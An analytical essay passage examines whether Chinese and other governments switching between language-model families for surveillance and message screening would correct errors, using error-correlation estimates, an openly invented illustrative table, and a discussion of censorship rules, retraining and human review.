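Switching model families removes most mistakes caused by a developer's own bug or bad update. For example, switching from Doubao to DeepSeek would end Doubao's refusals to label requests about organizing in China. But the replacement will have its own bugs, and it may repeat the old ones if it descends from the same weights. A government could also undo a bad update by going back to an earlier version of the old model.

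Switching model families helps with mistakes caused by a gap in training data if the new developer happened to collect text that the old one didn't. But if the web contains very little text in some dialect, both models will probably misread messages in that dialect.

Switching model families doesn't remove a distortion that political rules require if the replacement meets the same rules, for example because both developers had to drop the same websites. But developers also add restrictions that the rules don't strictly require, and switching can remove those, as the contrast between DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ suggests.

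Switching model families does not prevent mistakes caused by the government's own wrong instructions or false records, because officials give the new model the same material. In Xinjiang, according to the Blavatnik School of Government, a police platform flags people for using a VPN, having too many children or keeping an unusual amount of fuel. The alerts serve as grounds for detention. If officials gave these criteria to a language model, it would flag many of the same harmless people, regardless of who developed it.

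Vague laws cause a similar problem. China's Ethnic Unity Law, in force since mid-2026, forbids parents from instilling ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026, *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*). Unless officials explain whether that covers a lullaby in Uyghur, every model has to guess.

A mistake can have several causes. A model might misread a joke both because it learned from too few similar jokes and because its instructions don't mention satire. A replacement trained on more such jokes might get it right even if the instructions still don't mention satire.

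### How many mistakes would the new model repeat?

Suppose the old and new models each err on 10% of 10,000 messages. If ρ is their error correlation, the chance that the new model is wrong on a message that the old one got wrong is 0.1 + 0.9ρ. The table uses the average correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured with one type of probe, 0.26 for models from different families and 0.36 for models from the same family.

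| Error correlation | Old mistakes repeated | Old mistakes corrected | New mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independence) | 100 (10%) | 900 | 900 |
| 0.26 | 334 (33%) | 666 | 666 |
| 0.36 | 424 (42%) | 576 | 576 |

The government's model still makes 1,000 mistakes in every case. At a correlation of 0.26, two-thirds of them are on different messages than before. Switching to another family instead of another model from the same family corrects 90 more of the old mistakes but also adds 90 more new ones. With Gorbett and colleagues' other type of probe, the correlations were 0.35 across families and 0.42 within them, so the new model would repeat about 42% of the old mistakes if it came from another family and about 48% if it came from the same one.

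These correlations were measured on factual claims and may not hold for political judgments. Errors in those judgments might overlap less, because vague categories leave more room for models to disagree. But they could easily overlap more, because tests on simple facts leave out two of the causes above, banned topics and false records given to the models.

The next table shows how much this could matter. The numbers of old mistakes are invented, since nobody has published real ones.

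| Cause of the old model's mistakes | Old mistakes | Repeated after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own bugs | 200 | almost none |
| Gaps in common training data | 300 | 150 |
| Distortions that political rules require | 200 | 200 |
| The government's instructions and records | 300 | 300 |
| Total | 1,000 | about 650 |

If the new model still errs on 10% of messages and repeats 650 of the old mistakes, the correlation between the two models' errors is about 0.6. The switch would then correct only about a third of the old mistakes, instead of the two-thirds expected at a correlation of 0.26.

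Officials might not notice how many mistakes had survived the switch. If they test both models against their own files and a record is false, two wrong verdicts that match it will look right. The House Homeland Security Committee also warns that Chinese models' behavior can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss.

Gorbett and colleagues tested a way to find some shared errors without an answer key. They asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as whether one number is larger or smaller than another. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. The test exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted in their written answers. It can't expose a mistake when the models answer both claims consistently. For example, if a file wrongly lists a conviction, both models will accept that the person has one and deny that the person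 has none.

### Political conformity or different mistakes?

A government that wants to correct mistakes caused by Chinese political rules would do best to use a model trained under other rules. A foreign developer did not have to remove text about banned events, so its model is more likely to recognize an allusion to one. But a model that recognizes allusions to the 1989 protests can also describe those protests to any official who asks, which gives the government a political reason to reject it.

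Chinese authorities already discourage using foreign models. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* reports that they cite security and privacy, and that the starkest warnings come from the Ministry of State Security. According to Cowhig's *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), the ministry has also warned that AI could cheaply produce persuasive, human-sounding text on a scale that threatens the Party's leadership. For common uses such as answering questions and drafting documents, the government guidelines allow only models filed with the regulator.

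Officials also have practical reasons for caution, because a foreign company that hosts a model can see what its users do and cut them off. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted a suspected intelligence operation aligned with the Chinese government, according to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026). The operation had been misusing Claude since December 2025. If Anthropic's suspicion is correct, political objections don't stop everyone who works for the Chinese state from using an American model. The case also shows how easily such a user can lose access. Downloading a foreign model's weights would avoid that problem, but it wouldn't make the model politically acceptable.

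The government may lose less than it seems by rejecting foreign models, because political rules cause only some of the mistakes. Models from different countries also share many ordinary errors, and American models have learned from Chinese state media. In the invented example, a foreign model that avoided all 200 mistakes caused by the rules would still repeat about 450 of the original 1,000. It might also misread Chinese slang that a domestic model understands.

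Such mistakes would still do the government some harm, even by its own standards. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that authoritarian governments have reasons to allow some criticism, because it can reveal misconduct by officials and grievances that might otherwise grow. A screening model that treats every complaint as a threat would hide this information among false alarms. If its replacement learned the same caution from the same rules, the government would still be badly informed.

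A government outside China doesn't have to follow Chinese rules, so it could replace Qwen with an American or French model and avoid some of the distortions those rules cause. But if it required every supplier to remove the same texts about its own leaders, switching models wouldn't remove the resulting distortions.

### Can a state avoid this trade-off?

A state could exempt its internal systems from the political rules, as China's rules for public AI services probably already do. The government guidelines also let departments train special models for law enforcement. But an exemption doesn't remove the restrictions and gaps already in the weights of a public model. To avoid these, someone would have to train a new model on text that the rules exclude, which would cost much more.

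The guidelines don't suggest that Chinese officials want such an exemption. They call on departments to control "sensitive content" and decide which questions a model should refuse. They also recommend using news organizations' experience of content review to vet training data for government models. Because the Party supervises the press, this would probably extend political filtering to the state's own systems.

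Another option is to download a model's weights and train out the restrictions. This can probably remove refusals, since a few dozen examples were enough to add censorship in Naseh and colleagues' Taiwan experiment. Filling gaps in a model's knowledge is harder. The officials would first have to realize that events were missing, and then they would need suitable text about them.

Retraining can also make two models more alike. Du reports that the Emergency Management ministry's model learned from more than 5.1 million specialized documents. If the ministry replaced the underlying model and trained the new one on the same documents, any errors in the documents would carry over. The same would happen if a police force retrained both Qwen and DeepSeek on messages that its officers had mislabeled.

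A state could also keep human officers and older software as a different kind of check. Bishop describes how engineers protect nuclear plants with systems that work in different ways, such as shutdown rods and a concrete containment. An officer who can question a witness or recognize a local joke has sources of information that neither language model has. These checks would probably protect better against shared gaps in training data than a second model from the same country.

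Chinese agencies already rely on human checks to some extent. The guidelines include manual review, and judges can ignore the sentences that AI systems suggest. Cheung and Lau point out that local police forces still depend heavily on manpower. The Shanghai police specification adds a review by legal officers to the approval of important documents.

Human review is much less useful if reviewers rely on the model. If a model errs on 10% of messages and an officer reading them alone errs independently on 15%, both are wrong on 1.5%. If the officer instead sees the model's verdict first and accepts it without thinking half the time, both are wrong on 5.75%. The Shanghai specification makes such reliance possible. In theft, assault and dangerous-driving cases, software extracts the key facts and displays them to the officer who prepares papers for measures such as detention, and to the superior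 who approves them. If the software leaves out a fact that favors the suspect, both people may overlook it.

Officers who review only flagged messages can correct false alarms, but they never see the messages that the model wrongly passed. They may also share the model's bias. An officer who fears punishment for missing a call to protest, but not for flagging a harmless joke, has good reason to leave a doubtful flag in place.

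Older software can catch some mistakes whichever language model an agency uses. The Shanghai specification includes alarms for suspects close to the 24-hour limit in a police holding area, and for assault cases that officers decide without a medical assessment. These alarms work because they check simple facts about procedure, but they can't detect whether a message is satire.

Software that learns from past decisions is a weaker check. Jiangsu's high court has a system that predicts the sentence in each case and warns if the judge's sentence differs too much. If its predictions come from sentences that were too harsh, it will warn about the fair ones. Combining several kinds of software doesn't necessarily add a check either. Shanghai Government Procurement's *经侦信息综合应用（2026年升级改造）*, a tender for an economic-crime system, calls for large and small models that work together, but the models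 may divide the work rather than check each other.

Officers and older software usually work from the same files as the language models, so a false record can mislead all of them. The person the record describes is often best placed to point out the mistake. But according to ASPI, defense lawyers can't see or challenge the model behind Shanghai's criminal-case system.
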